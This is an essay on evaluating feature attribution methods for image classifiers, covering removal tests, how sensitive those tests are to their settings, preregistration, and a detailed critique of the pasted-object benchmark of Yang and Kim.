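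They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Of these, 44.1% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a challenge, and 35.3% had used a clear quantitative measure of correctness. Another 14.7%, or five people, had not evaluated correctness but expected the explanations to be right because they matched expectations, a practice Leavitt and Morcos had warned about six years earlier. The sample is small and mostly academic.

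### How removal tests work

Most quantitative evaluations are removal tests, which delete or replace features and record how the model's output or accuracy changes. They look objective because no human judges the map. The tester still makes a decision at every step:

1. Rank the features by their attribution scores, either one by one or in groups.
2. Delete features in some order. The tester can start with the highest scores, start with the lowest, or begin with an empty image and insert the highest-scoring features first.
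3. Replace what was deleted. A photograph can't have a missing pixel, so the tester fills the gap with black, an average colour, random noise or a blurred copy.
4. Re-run the same model on the altered image, or retrain a new model on altered images.
5. Aggregate the results into one number, such as the area under the curve of outputs or the correlation between the attribution scores and the changes in output.

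For the version called deletion, let $x_k$ be the photograph after the tester has replaced the $k$ highest-scoring features, $S$ the model's "bedroom" score and $L$ the number of steps. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, write the result as an average:

$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} S(x_k)$$

A low value is good, since it means that the score collapsed as soon as the top features were gone.

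Each version relies on a definition of importance that is usually unstated. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) rewrites eight common criteria in one notation to make these definitions explicit. The table lists the main kinds, plus retraining, which the paper leaves out.

| Version | What the tester does | What makes features important |
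|---|---|---|
| Deletion, comprehensiveness | Replaces the highest-scoring features | The output falls without them |
| Insertion, sufficiency | Keeps only the highest-scoring features | They are enough to hold the output up |
| Perturbing the rest | Alters the features outside the top group | The output stays steady while they remain |
| Infidelity, faithfulness correlation | Alters various sets of features | Their scores predict how far the output moves |
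| Remove and retrain | Replaces the top features in every image and trains again | A new model does worse without them |

Shanklin and colleagues show that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that these metrics measure different quantities, rather than one quantity with noise. If an explanation highlights a bed in an image, it could mean that the prediction depends on the bed or that the bed alone would support the prediction, and you can't tell which from the highlighting.

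### A classifier that accepts either of two objects

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for "bedroom" if it detects a bed or a pillow, and 0 otherwise. A photograph contains a bed, a pillow and a carpet, and the carpet has no effect on the output. Removing either the bed or the pillow alone doesn't change the output, because the other is still there. A test that removes one feature at a time would therefore assign zero importance to all three.

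Removing features cumulatively helps only in part. The following scores average the output over the three steps of each test:

| Order of importance in the map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Bed, pillow, carpet | 1/3 | 1 |
| Bed, carpet, pillow | 2/3 | 1 |
| Carpet, bed, pillow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The second map wrongly places the carpet above the pillow. Insertion gives it a perfect score, because the bed alone is enough and what is added after it makes no difference. Deletion gives it the same poor score as the third map, which puts the carpet first. Two testers using different tests could therefore rate the same map as perfect and as tied for worst, even if both did the arithmetic correctly.

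Real networks often have this kind of redundancy. A photograph of a bedroom usually contains several things that would each support the label.

### Unnatural images and retrained models

Replacing pixels also creates pictures unlike anything in the training data, so the model's output may change because the picture is unusual rather than because information is missing. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a classifier that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but whose prediction flipped to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the scan were blacked out and the tumour was left visible. In a removal test, those irrelevant parts would have counted as having a large effect.

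*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, a 2025 paper on removal tests, applied random masks that left most of an image's content visible, and the model still changed its prediction. The paper also found that existing removal tests are often poor at distinguishing valid attribution methods from randomly generated maps, which is a minimum requirement for such tests.

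Picard and colleagues measured how far the altered images lay from normal ones at each step. Insertion starts from an image made only of replacement pixels, and 80% of its score came from images still far outside the normal range. For deletion, 80% of the score came from fairly normal images. They also found a trade-off between removing information thoroughly and keeping the images normal, and none of the existing replacements they tested did both well. They propose generating a replacement image for each model, which improves the trade-off.

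Other fixes also require choices. Gevaert and colleagues stop after replacing 15% of the pixels, before the image becomes too odd, but someone has to choose that limit. Sridhar and colleagues leave the network unchanged and add a small correction to its outputs, trained so that predictions on masked inputs match those on the original inputs. This takes little compute and reduces the bias, but the explanations then describe the corrected model rather than the original network.

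Retraining changes the model much more. In ROAR ("remove and retrain"), the tester replaces the top-scoring pixels in all the images and trains a new model on them, so that gaps no longer look strange. Gevaert and colleagues object that this doesn't test an explanation of the original model. Suppose the original classifier relied entirely on beds and the map correctly marks them. After the tester blanks out every bed, the new classifier can learn to use pillows and curtains, and might also recognise the bed-shaped gaps, so its accuracy may hardly fall. The map would then look wrong even though it was right about the original classifier. ROAR is still a sensible test of which information a developer could do without (the risk null of the previous section).

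### How much the settings can change the winner

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, asked how much someone could manipulate the results of a removal test by adjusting settings that other researchers already use. They compared three methods: the gradient (called Saliency in their results); Kernel SHAP, which estimates SHAP scores from sampled inputs; and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the units. They varied the number of pixels removed at each step (three options), the replacement (two kinds of noise, or blurring) and whether they normalised the scores, which makes 18 combinations. They used images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing, chest X-rays and everyday photographs (ImageNet).

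On the digits, switching from uniform noise to blurring was enough to change the result. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Noise | Blurring |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

LRP went from last place to first. An author who had invented LRP could report only the second column and describe blurring as standard practice without saying anything false.

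Wickstrøm and colleagues then searched the 18 combinations for the best setting for one method at a time and found gains of up to 130%, though they don't give the formula for that percentage. The largest drop they list is for Saliency on the chest X-rays, from 23.28 to 4.23, or 82%. Some of that drop probably occurs because the scores seem to be sums over the steps of the test, so removing more pixels at each step means fewer steps and a smaller total. Wickstrøm and colleagues warn against comparing these scores between methods, since each method may have its own settings.

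The joint comparisons, where all methods share the same settings, are therefore more informative. On the chest X-rays, any of the three methods could come first, depending on the settings. LRP led under the original settings, while other settings put either Saliency or Kernel SHAP ahead by about 0.4 points. On ImageNet, Saliency led in every comparison listed, but some settings cut its lead over Kernel SHAP from 3.8 points to less than half a point.

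A short calculation shows why a search like this usually succeeds. Suppose two methods are equally good, so that each setting favours one or the other with a probability of one half. Three two-way choices, such as noise or blurring, small or large groups, and normalised or raw scores, give eight settings. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one setting favours a chosen method is

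$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^8 = \tfrac{255}{256} \approx 99.6\%$$

Real settings are not independent, because they share the same model, photographs and maps. For example, dividing a map by a positive constant leaves the order of its pixels unchanged, so a test that uses only the order gives the same result with or without that step. This reduces the eight settings to four distinct ones, and the chance falls to 93.75%. If all eight always agreed, it would be 50%. The true figure for a given study is somewhere in between, and a reader who sees only one setting can't work it out.

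Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every setting and averaging the ranks. On a scale where 0 is best, LRP got 0.29 over all four datasets, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and Saliency 0.41. Saliency had won on three of the four datasets under the original settings, so averaging changed the result. The gap between LRP and Kernel SHAP is tiny compared with the variation between settings. The procedure also takes a lot of computation, and someone still has to choose which settings to include. Adding another method can also change the ranks.

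Picard and colleagues later found the same instability in a larger test of more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The deletion ranking depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels. Insertion rankings were steadier, but they attribute this to the unnatural images, which favour whichever method most quickly restores an image the model finds familiar. Some newer papers have adjusted for this. In its main comparison on ImageNet, *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages every score over black, average-colour and blurred replacements. This removes the temptation to pick one of the three, but an average can hide that different methods win under different replacements.

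### What to write down in advance

The decisions that can change a verdict fit on one page. Take the task with the bamboo forests, bedrooms and green suitcase again, but with a classifier that sees whole photographs instead of two greenness readings. For each photograph with the suitcase, the tester has a second picture of the same scene without it, and expects a good map to leave the suitcase dark. A plan might look like this (the numbers are only illustrative):

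| Decision | Entry for the suitcase test |
|---|---|
| Sense of importance | The suitcase is unimportant if taking it out of the scene leaves the classifier's output unchanged |
| Region | The pixels inside the suitcase's outline, with no margin |
| Model | One trained classifier, with its weights saved; the maps explain the score of the predicted scene |
| Statistic | The suitcase's share of the map's total score, divided by its share of the image area, averaged over 200 photographs |
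| Negative scores | Use absolute values, since evidence against a label is still evidence |
| Normalisation | Divide each map by its own total, so that every photograph counts equally |
| Threshold | A ratio of 1, which is what an even grey map would get |
| Exclusions | Photographs the classifier gets wrong, and those where removing the suitcase moves the predicted probability by more than 0.01 |
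| Failing result | The 95% confidence interval for the average ratio lies entirely above 1 |

If the interval lies entirely below 1, the method passes, and if it includes 1, the test is inconclusive.

Even routine choices can change the result. Suppose the suitcase covers 5% of the picture, and a map gives it 6 units of positive score and 6 units of negative score, with 88 positive units elsewhere. If the tester adds the scores with their signs, the suitcase gets 0 and the map looks perfect. If the tester adds absolute values, the suitcase gets 12 units out of 100, which is 2.4 times its share of the picture, and the map looks bad. Thresholds are also hard to derive. Yang and Kim used a cut-off of 10% in a test with pasted dogs, but a different number would have been just as defensible.

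The first entry will be the most controversial. As with the two readings, the output may stay the same when someone removes the suitcase but change when they edit only some of its pixels. A supporter of gradient maps could fairly object that the gradient concerns the edits, so testing it by removal is unfair. The objection is a good one to raise while the plan is still a draft. If the supporter raises it only after the gradient has failed, nobody can tell whether they would have raised it if the gradient had passed.

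Testers sometimes need to change the plan, which is harmless if they do it before seeing how the attribution methods perform. Suppose a tester compares the pictures with and without the suitcase and finds that the classifier's "bedroom" probability falls by 0.3 when the suitcase is there, so the assumption about the model was wrong. The tester can train another classifier or predict a bright suitcase instead of a dark one, since neither decision depends on how any attribution method performed.

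The test becomes biased if the tester starts looking for signs that the classifier uses the suitcase only after seeing a favourite method highlight it. The search may find something true, but the tester wouldn't have searched if the method hadn't highlighted the suitcase, so only bad results get re-examined. The honest course is to report that the method failed the original test, then use new photographs to test whether the classifier uses the suitcase.

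### Preregistration and its critics

Medicine and psychology have a formal version of such a plan, called preregistration. Before carrying out a study, researchers file their hypotheses, methods and analyses with a public registry that records the date. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) proposed it for research on language technology, where they had found only four papers that mentioned it. Many of their questions concern things that are also in the suitcase plan: the hypothesis, the measurements, the parameter settings, the data and the analysis. Researchers may depart from the plan if they report the change and the reason. Exploratory work, which looks for hypotheses instead of testing them, needs no registration.

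Fixing the test before measuring can work in research on the insides of models. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026) tested the prediction that holonomy, roughly a measure of how much a language model's internal space twists around a point, would be greater along directions that carry meaning. Richards fixed in advance which results would confirm the prediction, falsify it or leave it undecided. The holonomy was smaller, which falsified the prediction. Richards revised the design once, to correct an error, before seeing any data from the experiment. The study did not test an attribution method, but a developer of one could use the same rules.

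*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) is written as a dialogue and distinguishes two bad practices. Fishing is keeping a hypothesis and varying the experiment until the results support it, while harking ("hypothesising after the results are known") is keeping the experiment and changing the hypothesis to fit. Picking the replacement that gives LRP the best score is fishing, and calling an unexpected bright carpet a discovered shortcut is harking. One speaker suggests that harking can be the lesser evil, because researchers who are free to change the hypothesis are less tempted to look for favourable data.

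Their most serious objection for attribution research concerns old datasets. A clinical trial clearly starts when the first patient receives a treatment, but most language research reuses public data, so a researcher can look at the results first and register the "prediction" afterwards. The same is true of testing attribution methods on ImageNet, where the photographs and many trained networks are free to download. The time stamp on a registration is therefore weak evidence that the prediction came first. The other speaker replies that this is a reason to collect new test data, which is sound advice but costs more.

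Rubin (2020), in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, goes further and argues that the original plan doesn't matter. If a researcher planned test A and ran test B, readers can judge whether B is a good test without knowing about A. Rubin would have researchers explain their choices, publish their data and code, and show how the conclusion changes under other reasonable analyses. For a removal test, that means publishing the result for every replacement, group size and normalisation. Wickstrøm and colleagues' digit results include both columns, so readers don't need to know which came first.

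For settings of this kind, Rubin's alternative seems better than a registered plan. It works on old datasets, and it doesn't rely on anyone's honesty about dates as long as the code is public and others can add settings that the researcher left out. It is weaker where the versions of a test define importance differently. In the example with the bed and the pillow, deletion and insertion disagree because the deletion score depends on what the classifier needs and the insertion score on what is enough for it. Publishing both scores is informative, but averaging them or counting how many versions a method wins mixes two definitions of importance. A developer who sees both scores can also still decide afterwards which definition to use.

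Shanklin and colleagues think the intended use of an explanation should settle that choice. In their example, a US lender that rejects a credit applicant must state the principal reasons. Under the official interpretation of the rules, these must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. That rules out any test that scores a reason highly because it sounds sensible, even though the model didn't use it. The rules still allow more than one method of selecting the reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile and naming the factors that account for most of the difference in score. A lender can publish results for several reference profiles, but it still has to define "principal reason" before it sees which factors rank highest, because otherwise it could pick the definition that yields the least embarrassing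 reasons.

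## The argument that an object should be unimportant to a scene label

The best-known attempt to guarantee that a feature is unimportant involves pasting an object, such as a dog, into photographs labeled only by scene. If dogs are equally common in bedrooms and bamboo forests, there is no obvious reason for a scene classifier to rely on the dog, so an attribution map that highlights the dog seems to be wrong.

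### Objects in ordinary photographs

The same reasoning fails for unaltered photographs, because objects are often the best evidence of a scene. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, studied a network that had learned 205 kinds of scene from 2.4 million photographs without object labels. They deleted pieces one by one from photographs in which people had outlined the objects, always choosing the piece whose removal lowered the correct scene's score the least. They stopped when the network got the scene wrong. The bed was among the last remaining pieces in 87% of bedrooms, the wall in 28% and a window in 21%. Bookcases remained in 96% of bookstores, and paintings in 81% of art galleries.

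They also showed crowd workers the 60 image segments that most strongly activated each unit in the network, and asked them to name what the segments had in common. Many units in the last pooling layer responded to one kind of object, such as lamps or buildings. The number of units that detected an object had a correlation of 0.84 with the number of scenes for which that object was the most informative, but only 0.54 with how common the object was. So the network had learned to detect mainly the objects that help to tell scenes apart. However, 115 of the layer's 256 units did not detect any object, and may have responded to textures or parts.

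This network was small by current standards, but a bed is still good evidence of a bedroom. A map that marked the bed would often have been right about what the network relied on, even though the network's labels named only scenes.

### Pasting objects at random

In *BIM*, later revised as *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) broke the link between object and scene by cutting ten kinds of object out of one public image collection and pasting them into ten kinds of scene from another. They scaled each object to between a third and a half of the scene's size and placed it at a random position. Each pairing of object and scene has 1,000 images, for a total of 100,000. The dataset's software package, *BAM* on PyPI (a public index of Python software), divides them into 90,000 for training and 10,000 for validation. It also supplies the same number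 of scenes without objects, and masks marking the object's pixels.

Yang and Kim first removed scenes that already contained the kinds of objects they were going to paste. To see why this matters, suppose that one tenth of the images of every scene have a pasted dog, but that one fifth of the original bedroom photographs, and none of the forest ones, already had a real dog. A dog, pasted or real, would then appear in 28% of bedrooms and 10% of forests. The pasted dogs would still be unrelated to the scene, but a network that can't distinguish them from real ones could use any dog as evidence that the scene is a bedroom.

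Each image has two labels. The scene classifier learns from the scene labels and the object classifier from the object labels, so for a dog in a bedroom the correct answers are "bedroom" and "dog". Many of the composites look odd, but Yang and Kim say this doesn't matter, because the object is only used to identify a region of the image.

### Four premises

Yang and Kim reason that only the scene can inform the scene classifier's prediction, because every object is equally common in every scene. Training therefore encourages the classifier to "ignore" the objects. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

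1. The pasted object is independent of the scene label, by design.
2. Something that is independent of the label does not help to predict it.
3. A well-trained model ignores whatever does not help.
4. A feature that the model ignores should get a low attribution score.

Premise 1 is that the object is marginally null in the data. This holds exactly for the whole collection because every pairing of object and scene has the same number of images. A dog appears in 10% of bedrooms and in 10% of every other scene, so learning that there is a dog leaves the odds of each scene unchanged. Because the testers assigned the objects at random, the object is causally null as well. However, Raskutti and colleagues proved that the two nulls are equivalent under random assignment only for values that the assignment could have produced. In this dataset, those values are the ten kinds of object but not the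 absence of an object, since every training image has one.

Premise 2 infers the conditional and risk nulls from the marginal null. The conditional null is that the object adds no information about the scene label beyond what the rest of the picture provides, and the risk null is that the best possible classifier would do equally well without the object. Premise 2 is still a claim about the task, not about any existing network.

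The premises before premise 3 are about the label, and their truth doesn't depend on whether anyone has trained a classifier. Premise 3 is about the model. It is a functional null: whatever the best classifier could do without has no effect on this classifier's output. In premise 4, the functional null becomes a standard for attribution methods.

### What the accuracy figures can show

Yang and Kim also checked this reasoning experimentally. They call an object unimportant if removing it doesn't significantly change the predictions, and they tested both classifiers on two sets of altered images. One set had the original scene without the object, and the other had the object with plain grey in place of the scene.

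| Test images | Scene classifier | Object classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object pasted into a scene | 94.0% | 91.1% |
| Scene without the object | 93.6% (first version of the paper), 95.5% (revised version) | 9.7% |
| Object over grey | 9.8% | 93.1% |

Any classifier would get about 10% on images of objects over a grey background, the same as guessing among ten labels. Yang and Kim treat the scene classifier's 9.8% as a sign that objects give it no evidence, but a classifier that used only the objects, which the test should detect, would score about the same. Suppose it answered "bedroom" whenever it saw a dog and had a similar fixed answer for each of the other nine objects. It would still be right one time in ten, because one dog in ten came from a bedroom. The 9.8% therefore confirms that the pasting was random (premise 1) but can't show whether the classifier ignores objects (premise 3).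 The object classifier's 9.7% on empty scenes is uninformative for the same reason.

The informative comparison is between scenes with and without the object. The scene classifier's accuracy fell by 0.4 points in one version of the paper and rose by 1.5 in the other. Either result is good evidence that the classifier does not need the object to label the scene. It is weaker evidence that the object has no effect, because accuracy only measures whether the highest-scoring label is the right one. If a pasted dog added 1 to the "bedroom" score of every image, and the correct scene always led by 5, accuracy would not change.

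An average can also hide changes in both directions. In the first version of the paper, 98.3% of the scene classifier's correct predictions stayed correct when the object was removed. On 10,000 images, 94.0% accuracy means 9,400 correct predictions, of which about 160 became wrong. The total fell by only 40, to 9,360, so about 120 wrong predictions must have become right. Removing the object therefore changed whether the prediction was correct on roughly 280 images, seven times the net change. That is still under 3% of the images, but a tester who illustrates a bad saliency map with one of those 280 would be using an image on which the object did matter.

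Yang and Kim reduce this problem by scoring attribution methods only on correctly classified images. They also compare the classifier's full output with and without the object, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are the same. The median divergence was about 0.00000008 where the predictions agreed and 1.0 where they differed.

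A very confident network produces tiny divergences even when its scores change a good deal, so the first of these figures doesn't prove that the object has no influence. With two labels, if the correct scene's lead over the other falls from 20 points to 16, the probability of the wrong label rises from about 2 in a billion to about 1 in 10 million. The divergence is then about 0.0000001, close to the median that Yang and Kim report. The gradient and several other methods explain the raw score, where a fall of 4 points is substantial. A test of whether the object affects "the output" should therefore measure the same quantity that the maps explain.

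### Images unlike the training data

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) object in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that the altered images are unlike any of the classifiers' training images, so low accuracy may only reflect how unusual the images are, as in other removal tests.

The objection is correct for the scene classifier on grey images, but it is hardly needed to explain the result, which would have been 10% anyway. It is weaker for the scenes without objects. The classifier did well on these even though they were also absent from training, and strange inputs are more likely to lower a good classifier's accuracy than to leave it intact.

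However, restoring the original scene both removes the dog and uncovers whatever was behind it. If the dog had been helping the classifier, removing it might lower accuracy by 2 points while the newly visible pillows and curtains raised it by 3.5. The net result would be the same 1.5-point gain as in the revised paper.

Replacing the dog with another pasted object that covers the same pixels would avoid most of this, because the classifier has seen all ten kinds of object in all ten kinds of scene and the replacement doesn't uncover anything. Few objects share an outline, so the tester would have to crop the replacement to the dog's shape, which is a little unnatural but much less so than a grey patch. This test would show whether it matters which object is there, but not whether it matters that there is an object at all.

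### How an uninformative object can help

Premise 2, that something independent of the label doesn't help to predict it, does not always hold. Exclusive-or and suppressor variables are counterexamples. A pasted object can act as a suppressor because it covers part of the scene.

Take a classifier that judges scenes by their average greenness, on a scale from 0 to 1. A bamboo forest scores 0.8 and a bedroom with green wallpaper 0.5. Now a brown dog with a greenness of 0 covers a quarter of the forest, and a bright green object with a greenness of 1 covers a quarter of the bedroom:

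$$0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0 = 0.6 \qquad\qquad 0.75 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 1 = 0.625$$

The bedroom now looks greener than the forest. To rank the forest as greener again, the classifier has to adjust for the colour and size of the pasted objects, although neither is evidence of the scene by itself. A map that marked the dog would then correctly show something the classifier uses.

The best reply is that averaging over the whole picture is a clumsy way to recognise a scene, and that a better classifier would leave the object out of the calculation. The design of the dataset supports this. Let $O$ be the pixels of the object, $M$ its outline and position, $V$ the part of the scene that remains visible, and $Y$ the scene label. The object was chosen without regard to the photograph, so

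$$I(O; Y \mid V, M) = 0$$

Someone who can see the visible part of the scene and knows the location of an object, such as a dog, can learn nothing more about the scene from the object's pixels, even by combining them with the rest of the image.

But the classifier receives only a grid of pixels, without the outline. It has to determine which pixels belong to the scene, and the dog's fur is a good clue that a region doesn't. The object can therefore help in one way, by indicating what to disregard. How much it helps has to be measured. The accuracy on scenes without objects suggests that this clue adds little when there is no object to disregard, but the composite images do contain one.

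### Whether training removes what does not help

A trained network might respond to the dog even if the dog were useless to the best possible classifier. Yang and Kim expect that it won't, saying in an appendix that training with an object that appears in every class makes the model's gradient with respect to that object small.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues give a reason for the same expectation. They argue that when a white border is added to randomly chosen images, any reliance on it harms performance, so a better model will be less distracted by it. This is sound up to a point, because a border that moves the output at random will sometimes push a prediction the wrong way. But a small push on a confident prediction barely harms performance, so a model can be highly accurate while a useless feature still moves its scores. Suppressors are also an exception, because relying on them improves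 performance.

*Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) goes directly against premise 3 by proving that certain networks learn useless features along with useful ones. In its two-class setting, "core" features determine the label perfectly, and "background" features are independent of it. The two kinds of feature don't overlap in the input, so the network could in principle separate them. Networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero unless their input is positive, still learned the background features during training, even with weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks unneeded weights.

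The mechanism is easiest to see in a single unit. Let the label $y$ be +1 for a bamboo forest and −1 for a bedroom, and let $z$ be the strength of a background feature, with the same average $\mu$ in both classes. Training changes a unit's weights only on images where the unit is active. For a unit that counts in favour of "bamboo forest", forests push its weights towards whatever the image contains, and bedrooms push them away. If the unit is active on a share $p_+$ of forests and $p_-$ of bedrooms, the average push towards the background feature is, in simplified form, proportional to

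$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu\,(p_+ - p_-)$$

A linear unit is always active, so $p_+$ and $p_-$ both equal 1 and the pushes cancel. A ReLU unit that has begun to specialise might be active on 90% of forests and 10% of bedrooms, which gives a push of $0.4\mu$. The unit learns to respond to dogs pasted into forests because it is mostly inactive for the dogs pasted into bedrooms, which would have pushed it the other way.

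Zhang and colleagues found that such a network still classifies well as long as the background features behave as they did in training, but fails when they change, in this case by switching from positive to negative values. Ordinary test accuracy therefore doesn't reveal the problem. The theorem shows that premise 3 doesn't follow from good training. It doesn't show that Yang and Kim's scene classifier responds to dogs, because it covers a far simpler network and an artificial kind of data. Yang and Kim's removal test is the right kind of response because it changes the background feature instead of assuming that the network ignores it. But it changes the feature in only one way and measures the result mostly by accuracy.

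### Dogs that the network already knew

The scene classifier's initial training is another reason to doubt that it was insensitive to dogs from the start. Yang and Kim started with ResNet50, a standard image network, already trained to classify ImageNet, a large image collection with many animal categories. They then trained all its layers further on the composite images.

Training on ImageNet encourages networks to recognise dogs. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues found that in one such network, 15 of the 256 units in the last pooling layer detected dogs, and several more detected legs and other parts of dogs. That network was older and simpler than ResNet50, but it was trained on the same dataset. The scene classifier therefore probably had dog detectors before it was shown any bedrooms with pasted dogs.

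Further training may not have removed the object detectors. If a dog detector makes the scene scores noisier, training will tend to reduce its influence. This effect fades once the classifier gets nearly all the training images right with high confidence, and any influence left by then may remain.

A defender of premise 3 can correctly reply that a dog detector is harmless unless its signal reaches the scene scores. A network can represent a dog in its middle layers and then give that information no weight, much as a person can notice a dog and still answer "bedroom". Finding dog detectors in the scene classifier therefore wouldn't refute the premise, but one has to measure their effect on the scores. Training from random weights would at least remove the head start, and Zhou, Booth and colleagues did so in their own experiments.

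### The outline left by a cut-out

Zhou, Booth and colleagues also point out that a scene with a dog-shaped piece missing still shows there is a dog. If a saliency map marks the background and leaves out exactly the dog's shape, the model may be using that shape, since the edge of the background traces it. They raise this mainly against a related test with birds and dogs, but Yang and Kim use a similar cut-out.

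The objection is stronger against the reverse claim, that the scene should be unimportant to the object classifier. The scene's pixels just outside the dog help define its outline, so they carry information about the object label. Neither of Yang and Kim's altered sets tests this. Objects over grey keep their outlines, because the grey stops where the dog begins, and the restored scenes have no outline. A scene with a flat grey hole in the shape of a dog would test it. If the object classifier predicted "dog" much more often than chance, the scene would be relevant to it.

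The dog's outline shows the scene classifier only that a dog is present, which doesn't help it identify the scene. But if the classifier responds to the dog's silhouette anyway, an accurate map may put the score on a thin band of scene pixels around the dog. A tester who adds up the scores inside the mask will then get a low total and wrongly conclude that the classifier ignored the dog.

### Objects that make the prediction worse

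In the revised paper, the scene classifier was more accurate without the object than with it, so pasting the dog in did affect its output. That is enough to raise the problem. Yang and Kim also report how removing the object affected the classifiers' confidence, but their text and table disagree. The text gives 86.7% for the scene classifier, while the table gives 79.5% for the scene classifier and 86.7% for the object classifier.

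A pasted object can lower a scene label's score by hiding part of the scene or by counting as evidence against the label. Suppose the "bedroom" score is 10 for the original photograph and 7 with a dog pasted over the pillow. If every other object pasted in the same place also gives 7, the score fell by 3 points because the pillow is hidden, and it doesn't matter that the object is a dog. If another object gives 9, the dog itself accounts for 2 of the 3 points, perhaps because the network associates dogs with parks. Replacing the dog with other objects can distinguish these cases, but restoring the whole photograph can't.

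Whether a map should mark a dog that lowers the score of the correct scene depends on what the user wants to know. Someone who wants to know why the classifier answered "bedroom" would not expect to find the dog among the reasons, but an engineer who wants to know why it sometimes fails would need the map to mark the dog.

Measures differ in whether they count negative attributions. Yang and Kim count only positive ones, because they are looking for features that a method wrongly presents as evidence for the prediction. A strongly negative score on the dog therefore doesn't count against a method. Zhou, Booth and colleagues add up absolute values, so a negative score counts as much as a positive one of the same size.

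Counting only positive attributions makes sense for a method such as Integrated Gradients, where a negative attribution means that the feature lowered the score relative to the baseline. It makes less sense for the plain gradient, where a positive attribution means that slightly increasing the pixel's value would raise the "bedroom" score. This can be true of a pixel on a dog even when the dog lowers that score, so dropping the negative half of a gradient map doesn't isolate the evidence for "bedroom".

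### The object and the pixels it covers

Premise 4, that an ignored feature should get a low score, is the least controversial of the four for anyone who wants to explain the model. Raskutti and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients satisfies it exactly, giving a score of zero to any feature that has no effect on the model anywhere between the baseline and the input.

The argument is about an object, but the method scores pixels. The scene classifier doesn't ignore the pixels the dog covers. Painting a bed there would probably raise the "bedroom" score, and the same is true of almost any part of the image. Those pixels are therefore not globally null. They may not be locally null either, since a slight change that makes the dog's back look more like a blanket could raise the score a little. But the classifier may well ignore the difference between a dog and some other object pasted in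 that place.

An attribution map that highlights the dog is not always wrong. With a black image as its baseline, Integrated Gradients compares the dog with a black patch. If the classifier treats a dog and a truck alike but treats both differently from a black patch, a non-zero score for the dog is correct for that comparison. A supporter of the method can fairly say that the pasted-object test makes a different comparison.

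In other cases, the map highlights the dog by mistake. Grad-CAM builds its maps from units that each respond to a sizeable area. In the scene network of Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, units in the last pooling layer responded to patches about 72 pixels wide on average. A unit centred on the dog's ear might be responding to the headboard behind it, and the map would then attribute the headboard's contribution to the dog. If replacing the dog doesn't change the score, a viewer who takes this map as evidence that the dog mattered will be wrong.

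### The claim that survives

The random pasting guarantees only that the object, taken by itself, carries no information about the scene label. Anything about the model has to be measured, for a stated kind of change. Let $x_o$ be a photograph with object $o$ pasted into it, $x_{o'}$ the same photograph with another of the dataset's objects covering the same pixels, and $S$ the scene score that the saliency map explains. The tester chooses a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ in advance and checks whether

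$$\max_{o'} \left| S(x_o) - S(x_{o'}) \right| \le \varepsilon$$

Suppose that, for a particular trained classifier and photograph, swapping the pasted object for any other in the set changes the scene label's score by no more than a chosen tolerance. An attribution method meant to measure the effect of such a swap then makes a false positive attribution if it gives the object's pixels a high score.

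## Comparing importance between models and between images

An attribution score is high or low only in comparison with other scores. If a method gives a pasted dog an average of 0.3 for a scene classifier that ignores dogs, that may be a serious false positive or negligible, depending on the scores the same method gives to features that matter. Yang and Kim point out that 0.3 can indicate an important feature in one method and an unimportant one in another. They therefore claim only that the dog should matter more in one situation than in another, and they check whether a method's scores follow that order.

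A "method" that gives every pixel of every image zero would also win a test that simply rewarded low scores on the dog. Tests with similar flaws are still in use. Domeniconi and colleagues show that Complexity, a measure that rewards compact maps, gives its best score to an all-zero map. Average Drop, which keeps only the highlighted parts of an image and checks whether the model's confidence falls, gives its best score to a map that highlights everything. Combining measures doesn't always help. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a map with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels did about as well as real methods on a published combination of three measures.

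Comparing two scores gives an all-zero map no advantage, because the map shows no difference where there should be one. But the tester never learns the correct score. *XAI-Units* (2025), a toolkit of unit tests for explanation methods, lists Yang and Kim's benchmark as having no ground truth, which is fair if ground truth means the correct score for each feature.

### The average score of a region

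Yang and Kim's measures all start from the average score inside the object's outline. Let $e_i$ be the score of pixel $i$, and let $m_i$ be 1 inside the outline and 0 elsewhere. For a model $f$ and an image $x$,

$$g(f, x) = \frac{\sum_i m_i\, e_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

In an invented example, a dog covers four pixels with scores of 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so their average is $g = 0.3$. Dividing by the number of pixels stops a large dog from counting more than a small one. $G(f)$ is the average of $g$ over the correctly classified images.

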